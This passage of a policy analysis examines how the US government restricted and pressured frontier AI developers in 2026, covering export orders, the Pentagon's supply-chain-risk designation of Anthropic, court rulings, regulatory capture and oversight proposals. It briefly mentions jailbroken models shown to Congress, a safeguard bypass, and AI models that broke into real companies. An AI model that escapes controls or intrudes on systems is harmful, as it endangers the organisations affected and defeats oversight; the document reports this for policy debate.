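In this example, the reason for the stop disappears within days, once somebody has run the tests. So the argument supports a power to act within hours, but does little to justify an order that lasts "until further notice", as Lutnick's did, without stated conditions for lifting it. Conner accepts that the president may need a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

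Acting quickly also helps only with models that a company runs on its own servers. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that action after release won't always succeed, particularly against open models. The government would have to act before those models are released, which is an argument for early testing like the testing OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6.

Better rules could still be made quickly. Lawyers at Mayer Brown suggest that the Commerce Department could use an existing holding category for newly controlled items to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance what might lead to a restriction.

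### Was it voluntary?

OpenAI's delay was voluntary in the sense that no public order required it. Whether the company had a real choice depends on what it expected to happen if it refused. In an invented example, a company loses $10 million for each day it delays a launch and $30 million for each day of a forced shutdown, when customers already rely on the model. A 13-day delay would cost $130 million, and an 18-day shutdown would cost $540 million. If the company thinks refusing has more than about a 24% chance (130 ÷ 540) of leading to that shutdown, agreeing to the delay has the lower expected cost.

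Officials wouldn't need to threaten anyone for this to work. OpenAI had watched the Commerce Department shut down its main rival's best models two weeks earlier. HSF Kramer's lawyers warn other companies that the possibility of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary framework.

Some evidence suggests that fear wasn't OpenAI's only reason for limiting the launch. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with officials, or shared some of their concerns. But Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on the day, and it is hard to believe that the order against Anthropic played no part in his decision.

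The GPT-5.6 delay was therefore legally voluntary, but "voluntary" poorly describes the choice OpenAI faced. The June order was not voluntary at all. On 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, but it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

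## What relationship do these claims create between a company and a government?

In June 2026, Anthropic was advising the US government on how to use its Mythos models, giving agencies access to them, obeying an export order against two of the models, and suing the Defense Department in two courts. A company that tells a government its model matters for national security can easily end up doing all four, because officials want to understand the model, use it and control it, and if the two sides disagree badly enough, they go to court.

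Each role is ordinary by itself, but every pair of them creates a conflict of interest.

| Roles held together | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|
| Adviser and supplier | The company can describe a threat in a way that makes its own product look like the answer |
| Adviser and supervised company | The company helps officials decide what counts as dangerous, and they then judge its models by that standard |
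| Adviser and opponent in court | The government's side may use the company's warnings against it, so it has a reason to give fewer |
| Supplier and supervised company | Officials who rely on a model may hesitate to restrict it, or may threaten to restrict it to get better terms |
| Supplier and opponent in court | The company may drop a good case to keep a contract, and officials may cancel a good contract to punish a lawsuit |
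| Supervised company and opponent in court | The company may avoid suing officials who will judge its next model, and they may treat it more harshly if it does sue |

Some of these conflicts have already appeared. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, mentions that days after officials suspended Anthropic's models because of a flaw, the White House and the company began working on a way to assess the severity of flaws in AI models. Anthropic knows a lot about the subject, but it would benefit from a standard that rated its own models' flaws as minor.

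Anthropic's public warnings have also been used against it in court. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with President Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier models in support of the Pentagon. Those statements are weak evidence that Anthropic would tamper with a military model, but lawyers who read the filing may advise other developers to warn the public less.

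### How the Pentagon came to call its supplier a risk

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down.

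Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do.

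On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's refusal then conflicted with the department's general purchasing policy as well as with one contract.

The Pentagon also had the practical objection that a commander under attack can't wait for a software supplier to answer the phone. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that they would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

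At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon put its reasons in writing later, in a four-page memo that Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received it on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

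### Two courts, two answers

The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon turned to the rarely used Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) when it could simply have stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under a second law, Section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk differently. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March.

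On 26 March, the California court blocked the government's actions, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Gellis and Masnick report on the blog Techdirt that the company won a permanent injunction. In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
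|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| What the government had done | Banned Anthropic across the government, told contractors to cut all ties with it, and designated it a risk | Excluded it from Pentagon systems and contract work |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do restrictions made in good faith count? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
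| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

The D.C. Circuit's ruling depends heavily on the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, FASCSA covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

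The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company openly building safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described different threats.

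Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition all of these companies manipulate their products. The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding a company was necessary for national security, but courts rarely second-guess that judgment, especially during a war. In April, the same court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

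Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

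Until that changes, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic, but the rest of the government can still buy from it. Contractors are in a harder position because a company that builds software for both the Pentagon and a civilian agency may have to remove Claude from one product and keep it in the other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create these risks.

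### Can both judgments be sound?

The D.C. Circuit and the California court can both be right about the supply chain laws, because the laws have different definitions. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both courts examined Hegseth's motives for what he did over the same few days. Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied on Hegseth's post, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and on Michael's memo, which said that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit emphasised the contract term that Anthropic had refused.

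One way to reconcile them is to suppose that if Amodei had refused quietly, the Pentagon would still have dropped Claude over the contract but wouldn't have told every contractor to boycott Anthropic. This fits much of the evidence but not all of Lin's ruling, because she found that even the narrower designation was retaliation.

The government also judged Anthropic to be both a security risk and a valuable partner. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos Preview. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed further work together.

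A government can reasonably distrust a supplier for one job and use it for another, because some failures do more harm than others. An NSA analyst loses an afternoon if Mythos Preview refuses to examine a piece of software, but people may die if a missile-defence system fails to fire. The D.C. Circuit was referring to the second kind of failure when it wrote of a defence system that might "fail to engage".

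But the Pentagon didn't draw this distinction. On 5 March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems, which include the NSA's, within 180 days. The reported use in April fell within that period, so it may not have broken the order. Still, a department that truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to start using a new and more powerful model from the same company.

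The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, whatever the contract said. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is even harder to reconcile with that fear, because forcing an unwilling company to supply a model would make secret changes more likely.

Some of the technical arguments for the designation also failed. The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before using it. Those tests could miss a rare refusal, but they could miss one in any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI systems of its kind.

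The evidence suggests that the Pentagon had a sound reason to stop buying Claude for weapons but a much weaker case for calling Anthropic a threat to the nation. Trump's view of the company seemed to change quickly. When asked in June whether it was a national security threat, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," according to Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*.

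### Capture: when the state adopts the company's account

Capture happens when an agency depends so much on a company's knowledge that it comes to see the world as the company does. This can happen without bribery. An official who has four weeks to assess a model and few technical staff will naturally ask its developer what the results mean.

The conditions for capture exist in the United States. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget and little independence, and the largest developers had reportedly seen a draft of the government's testing framework that smaller ones hadn't. Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. In these private talks, the companies were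 advising officials on safety while trying to protect their sales to the same government.

The talks may have produced good safety measures, since several developers' models had recently broken into real companies and the developers understood those incidents best. But the measures are secret, so the public can't tell whether officials improved the companies' proposals or just accepted them. The secrecy is evidence that there was an opportunity for regulatory capture, but only weak evidence that it occurred.

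There is also evidence against it. Officials rejected Anthropic's view that the bypass behind the June suspension was minor, choosing between its account and Amazon's with help from the NSA. But Amazon had brought them the problem, so the government still depended on industry to notice it.

A captured government would be most likely to accept claims that nobody outside the industry can check. For example, a developer might say that only a large company can handle a dangerous model safely, and officials might then write rules that only large companies can meet. Outsiders could detect this by comparing the companies' proposals with the final rules, if the government published both.

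### Coercion: when the state punishes or extracts

The evidence for coercion is stronger because much of it is public. Hegseth set a deadline and named the penalties. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. A federal judge then examined the government's reasons and found that it had retaliated unlawfully, although the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim about the FASCSA designation.

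The pressure affected far more than military contracts. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The company made that estimate for its own lawsuit, but Hegseth's order to military contractors would have hurt any business that sells to large companies.

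The Pentagon's defenders can reply that every buyer sets terms and that losing a customer isn't persecution. Michael welcomed the D.C. Circuit's ruling because, he said, no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Elected governments should decide how their armies fight, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Amodei had offered to help it switch. The objection is to everything the government did beyond choosing another supplier.

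The pressure failed in the sense that Anthropic kept its two limits. But Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world and could afford two lawsuits. A start-up with one large defence customer would probably agree to drop such limits.

In an October court filing, 17 former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, warned about this effect on other companies. They argued that developers can't promise to build safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also called the process a "sham" because Hegseth had announced the result before his department wrote down its reasons.

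Reviews before release could give officials another way to pressure companies. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might begin by asking for protection against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He points to China, where officials turned a register of algorithms into an approval system that also covers political content. Loesel is warning about what could happen and offers no American example.

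Capture and coercion can also happen together. A company that fears losing its contracts has a reason to tell officials what they want to hear. If officials then rely on that advice, their threats to cancel contracts have made them less well informed.

### Who gets left outside

When a government and a company choose which trusted partners get a model early, they also decide who has to wait for it. Louise Marie Hurel, writing for RUSI, argues that early government access can protect a developer from competitors and help it win public contracts. The partners gain too, because a security company that gets a powerful model six weeks early can find flaws in its customers' software while its rivals are still using the old one.

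Smaller developers have less to offer in these negotiations. They may lack staff with security clearances, lawyers who know export law, and contacts in the White House. Rivals can also benefit when a competitor falls out of favour. Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. But some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, perhaps because they could imagine the same thing happening to their own companies.

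Independent researchers face a different problem. Even those with access to a model often don't know what kind of access they have. Some security researchers told Hurel's team or others that they were unsure how freely they could probe a model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. A researcher who finds nothing wrong may have had a version with too many restrictions.

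The June suspension showed allied countries that the United States could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. For example, a hospital in Lyon that had built its security around Claude Fable 5 would have lost access to the model because of a dispute in Washington.

European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France shortly afterwards, but according to RUSI they didn't discuss the order. The European Commission had recently announced a "technological sovereignty" package to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Projects this large take months to prepare, so the June order probably didn't cause them, but it gave their supporters a good argument. Hurel doubts that the projects will bring full independence.

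American companies have noticed the problem. After Trump's tariff announcements in 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. This may reassure customers, but a lawsuit could take months, and a hospital would still need its software every day during that time.

Countries can also turn to open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. The most capable of these are often Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A government might reasonably accept a model that is several months behind the best American ones in return for reliable access. If many do, American restrictions meant to keep China behind could help Chinese companies win customers.

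A government can demand access more openly, as the EU does. Its AI Act gives the AI Office published powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models, with help from independent experts. Hurel contrasts these powers with the classified American threshold, but she also reports that developers are reluctant to give a regulator access. They may be more open with a security agency that also buys their products. That is convenient for the agency but makes it a less independent judge.

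### The case for working closely

Despite these dangers, a government and a developer sometimes need to share secrets. The developer knows what its model can do, and an intelligence agency knows what a hostile state's hackers can already do. If they work separately, the developer may raise an alarm about a skill those hackers have had for years, or overlook a modest improvement that removes their last obstacle.

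Timing is another reason. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it gave Mythos Preview to anyone outside the company. If it had told everyone at once, attackers would have had as much warning as the people defending government networks. Anthropic's cleared staff could also discuss classified systems that an academic tester would never see.

A government can assign different officials to buy a model, judge its safety and punish its maker. Loesel proposes that developers share important new models with the Commerce Department's testers a few weeks before release, without giving officials the power to block it. Hurel wants published criteria for reviews and trusted partners. She also wants access to be limited to what a test needs and to end on a set date. She argues that shared rules would also help companies resist political pressure, since each could point to the same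 standard instead of negotiating alone.

Close cooperation also depends on the company being able to give unwelcome advice. When Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, he was sharing information that a developer is best placed to have. He may have been wrong, and Anthropic had other reasons for its position. But the next supplier to find such a weakness now knows what happened to Anthropic, and may decide not to warn the Pentagon.

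## Who can check a government decision that the public cannot see?

When the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Howard Lutnick signed the letter, so Anthropic knew whom to argue with. But the letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, and no one independent of the administration had to examine the evidence. The quickest way to end the order was to persuade Lutnick.

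Holding an official to account for a decision takes at least four things. People must know who made the decision. That official must record a reason at the time, since it is easy to think of a better one later. Someone who doesn't answer to the official must be able to see the evidence, including the secret parts. And somebody else must have the power to correct the decision.

All four can work without the public seeing any secrets. Suppose the NSA labels Heron, an invented model, as covered because testers recorded it breaking into 26 of 40 secret targets, above the threshold of 20. A judge reads the test logs, finds that the testers counted ten failures as successes, and removes the label because the true score is 16. The public learns that the NSA made a mistake, but attackers learn nothing about the targets. The judge needed access to the logs to find the mistake and the power to remove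 the label to correct it.

A good check also has to catch officials' mistakes both when they restrict a harmless model and when they clear a dangerous one. The developer will object to the first mistake but has no reason to object to the second.

### Congress

Congress can subpoena documents, cut an agency's budget and change the law. How well it uses these powers depends on what its members know.

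In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, Anews reported, citing Axios. The sessions focused mainly on critical infrastructure security. A committee aide called them "proactive engagement".

Staff can learn what a company believes from a briefing like this, but it is weak oversight. The company chooses which results to show, and the staff have no tests of their own to compare them with. Because the session is classified, they can't ask an uncleared expert whether the results are impressive.

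In the same month, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have told the staff what officials had said to it, but not what those officials knew or how they had reached their view. A company that needs the officials' goodwill for its next release may also hesitate to criticise them.

Around the same time, committee members saw a demonstration of jailbroken models, which had their safeguards removed or bypassed. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary". A demonstration can prove that a model gives dangerous answers, but the audience doesn't see how often the model fails or how much of the same information they could find with a web search. Members would learn more if the government's own testers gave them the full results, including the failures.

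Public hearings let members of Congress question rival witnesses under oath. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a transcript of one held on 4 June, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The witnesses came from Google, an industry-supported group, a software-security company and a civil-liberties organisation. The chair, Andy Ogles, said his subcommittee would watch closely how CISA carried out its part of the order. But nobody from CISA, the NSA or the Commerce Department testified, so members couldn't question the people who would run the framework.

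Members of Congress have also written letters. Several senators asked the administration about the unpublished framework, according to the Center for American Progress, and in August Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. On 10 August, 19 House members urged the Speaker to schedule hearings with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about the summer's break-ins. A similar group wrote to both men asking for details and complained that Anthropic hadn't released the relevant logs. Neither man had replied publicly when MeriTalk covered the letters.

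A subpoena is much harder to ignore than a letter, but the majority party normally controls subpoenas, and most of the August letter-writers were in the minority. Their position should improve in January, when Democrats will control both houses, according to the November policy roundup by Lau, Frame and colleagues.

Even members of Congress who see secret evidence may be unable to use it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee and knew this was wrong, but he couldn't say so without revealing classified information. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed it to the public by leaking documents in June 2013.

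### Courts

A developer can ask a court to cancel a restriction. In most disputes with a federal agency, it would rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Roughly, this means that the agency ignored important evidence or gave a reason that doesn't fit the evidence.

But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of review, so anyone challenging the June order had to argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export-control statute or violated the Constitution. The claim that an online answer isn't an export fits the first argument, but neither argument leaves much room for the claim that Amazon's bypass was trivial, although the dispute began with that bypass.

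Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, so there was no order for a judge to cancel. Nobody is likely to sue if the government mistakenly clears a model, either, because federal courts hear cases only from people who can show that a decision injured them. A water utility that merely feared an attack involving a model the NSA had cleared would probably fail that test.

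Courts can suspend an order within days, but a full judgment usually takes months, and the June controls lasted about 18 days. When the Commerce Department lifted them, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Once a restriction is lifted, the government can argue that the case is over, but it doesn't always win. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List after officials had taken him off it, because they hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back for the same reasons.

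Federal judges don't need a security clearance to read classified documents. The government usually shows them the documents in private, without the other side's lawyers, who then can't point out errors. The secret court that approves surveillance in intelligence cases normally hears only from the government. In March 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general checked a sample of 29 FBI applications to that court. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four of them, and the inspector general's staff found apparent errors in all 25 of the others. The department, reviewing its own work, later concluded that very few of the errors mattered.

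Since 2015, the surveillance court has been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers who can get clearances and argue against the government. A similar panel could help a judge assess a secret AI benchmark, provided the panel included engineers.

A company has some right to see the evidence behind a government decision against it. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese citizens, to sell wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the order. But the ruling didn't entitle Ralls to the classified evidence, and the court didn't review the president's judgment of the risk.

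Judges sometimes avoid secret evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The Court declined to consider classified material that the government had submitted, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased it had done so.

At other times, the government keeps the evidence from the judge as well. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a military plane that was carrying secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. Decades later, the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It contained little about the secret equipment and a lot about the plane's poor maintenance.

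Judges also tend to defer to the government on security. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that courts have traditionally been reluctant to interfere in military and national-security matters unless Congress has told them to. The two rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain designations show how much the result can depend on the statute and the judge.

Judges can notice when an official's reason contradicts the evidence or changes during the case, even though they can't rerun a hacking test. They can do this much better if the official had to write the reason down at the start.

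### Watchdogs inside the government

The NSA has an inspector general, an official who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking inside the agency. The inspector general can read classified files and interview staff without waiting for anyone to sue, and so could catch mistaken clearances as well as mistaken restrictions.

Rechecking a few decisions can be enough to find a mistake. Suppose the NSA reviews 12 models in a year and gets three of them wrong. An inspector general who rechecks four at random has about a 75% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 126/495, where 495 is the number of ways to choose four models from 12 and 126 is the number of ways to miss all three mistakes). Because the selection is random, the agency can't know in advance which four to prepare.

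But inspectors general can only recommend changes, and their independence has limits. The Defense Secretary can stop some of their investigations on national-security grounds, but must tell Congress. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general at once. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so its staff don't answer to the president. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises Executive Order 14409 for giving the GAO no role. A congressional committee could still ask the GAO to audit the framework, because the GAO's powers come from statute. Getting access is the practical problem, since intelligence agencies have often resisted GAO audits. The GAO also can't overturn a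 decision.

Hickok also objected that the public could not get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. That is probably true of the benchmark itself, since the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records. But the framework is unclassified, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages of related records.

Officials can still use other exemptions to withhold internal advice and companies' trade secrets, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. An agency may even refuse to confirm that a record exists. A requester can ask a judge to read disputed records in private. A requester who wins gets the documents, but this doesn't change the decision they describe.

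### When the NSA asked to read cryptographers' papers

The NSA has reviewed privately developed technology before. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing work on cryptography, the science of secret codes, which governments had largely kept to themselves. The NSA feared that if foreign states used this research, it would no longer be able to read their messages. In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society warning that publishing such work might break arms-export rules.

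The agency's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a more orderly system. In 1981, a study group under the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary one. Researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency would ask for changes if it saw a danger. If the two sides disagreed, a panel of five people with security clearances would read the paper and advise them. The NSA would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list provided by the council. The researcher could still publish the paper, whatever the panel advised.

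One member of the study group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research. But the NSA seems to have objected to few papers, and the field grew quickly. Encryption developed through public research now protects online banking and most other internet traffic. The NSA may also have lost a lot of intelligence as a result, but the evidence for that is secret.

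Researchers' freedom to publish probably did more than the panel to keep the NSA in check, because the agency had to persuade them not to publish. This check was weaker when an employer made the decision. In 1989, Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Other researchers later found weaknesses in one of the ciphers, which they could hardly have done if the paper had stayed secret.

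Executive Order 14409 has no panel like the one in the 1981 plan, which could see the secrets and included members the NSA hadn't chosen. A professor who ignored the NSA's advice also risked much less than an AI company has risked since the June order.

Officials had a stronger reason to review papers before publication than they now have to review many AI models before release. Nobody can recall a published paper, but a developer can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers. Open-weight models are more like papers, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

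### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office shows defence agencies any patent application that might affect national security. If an agency decides that publishing the invention would be harmful, the office must order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. An inventor who discloses it can go to prison for up to two years.

Davida had received one of these orders himself in 1978, three years before his dissent, for an encryption device. His university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order within a few months. The same year, it withdrew an order against a group of Seattle inventors who had designed a cheap voice scrambler and gone to the press.

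In 1987, the US Army obtained an order covering an identification method that three Israeli scientists had already described at conferences. The government dropped the order within weeks, after other researchers and a newspaper asked questions about it.

Publicity corrected all three mistakes faster than a formal appeal probably would have. Most inventors don't have a university or a newspaper behind them, and a secrecy order makes seeking publicity risky. They can appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who serves the same president as the agency that asked for secrecy. They can also claim compensation, but they have to prove how much they lost on an invention they weren't allowed to sell.

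Under the Act, a peacetime order lasts for one year, and the agency must then decide whether the country still needs it. Agencies renew nearly all of them. Figures that the Federation of American Scientists obtained through freedom-of-information requests show 5,135 orders in force at the end of the 2010 fiscal year and about 6,000 in 2022. During fiscal 2010, the government issued 86 new orders and lifted 32, or about 0.6% of the total. If it lifted the same share each year, more than half of the orders would still be in force a century later.

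Some of this secrecy is surely justified, since many of the orders cover inventions that the government paid for, such as weapons parts. But an agency that renews its orders on its own has little reason to let them expire. A time limit is much more effective if officials have to persuade someone outside the agency before renewing an order.

### Summaries and outside testers

Officials could publish a lot about their reviews without revealing the secret tests. De Mooy wants them to release yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. They would also give Congress an unclassified summary and promptly tell the public about any restriction and the reason for it. If most reviews took ten days and one company's took 50, reporters and lawmakers would know to ask about the longer one.

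She would also limit officials to a fixed list of outcomes. They could let a model proceed, attach conditions, allow a limited launch, delay the launch for a set time while they gathered evidence, or restrict the model under a named law. Each decision would need a written explanation, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. If officials stopped reporting, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and the programme would eventually end unless Congress renewed it.

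These rules would put the reason for a decision on record and provide some power to correct it. They wouldn't ensure that the summaries are accurate, because the officials who made the decisions would write them. A summary is much more useful if somebody independent has seen the evidence behind it. Congress would also need to write the duty to publish into law. Otherwise, the administration could end it with an instruction, as it reportedly ended CAISI's evaluations.

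The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent tester. The government already funds research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that are run by universities and non-profits and do classified work in secure facilities. Under the plan, one of these centres would run the classified benchmark on a company's model and send the government a secret report. For each standard, the centre would report the result as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

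The third option, "undetermined", is valuable because it would stop officials from treating a weak test as evidence of danger or safety. The plan resembles an existing system for cloud computing, in which accredited assessors test a service's security and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) estimates that the extra step would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the lowest of these figures is twice the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The step would also take time, although the centres already have the staff and buildings to start with.

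The federation argues that the centres have no stake in the result because developers don't fund them. That protects them from the companies, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work. A centre that kept contradicting the NSA might worry about its next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department. That centre would instead depend on the department that restricted Fable 5.

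The NSA's director could also ignore the centre's report without anyone outside the government knowing. Congress could fix this by requiring the director to explain any disagreement in writing and send the explanation and the report to the intelligence committees.

### What two bills would do

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government restrict a dangerous model and would set rules for doing so. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

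| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of CISA |
| What must happen first | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident, such as a loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary can renew | None |
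| Appeal to the department | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours, which fails if nobody answers in five days |
| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds | Within 60 days of the order |
| What Congress gets | The order and its basis within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| What the public gets | Final orders with reasons, and decisions to lift an order, minus sensitive details | Nothing required |

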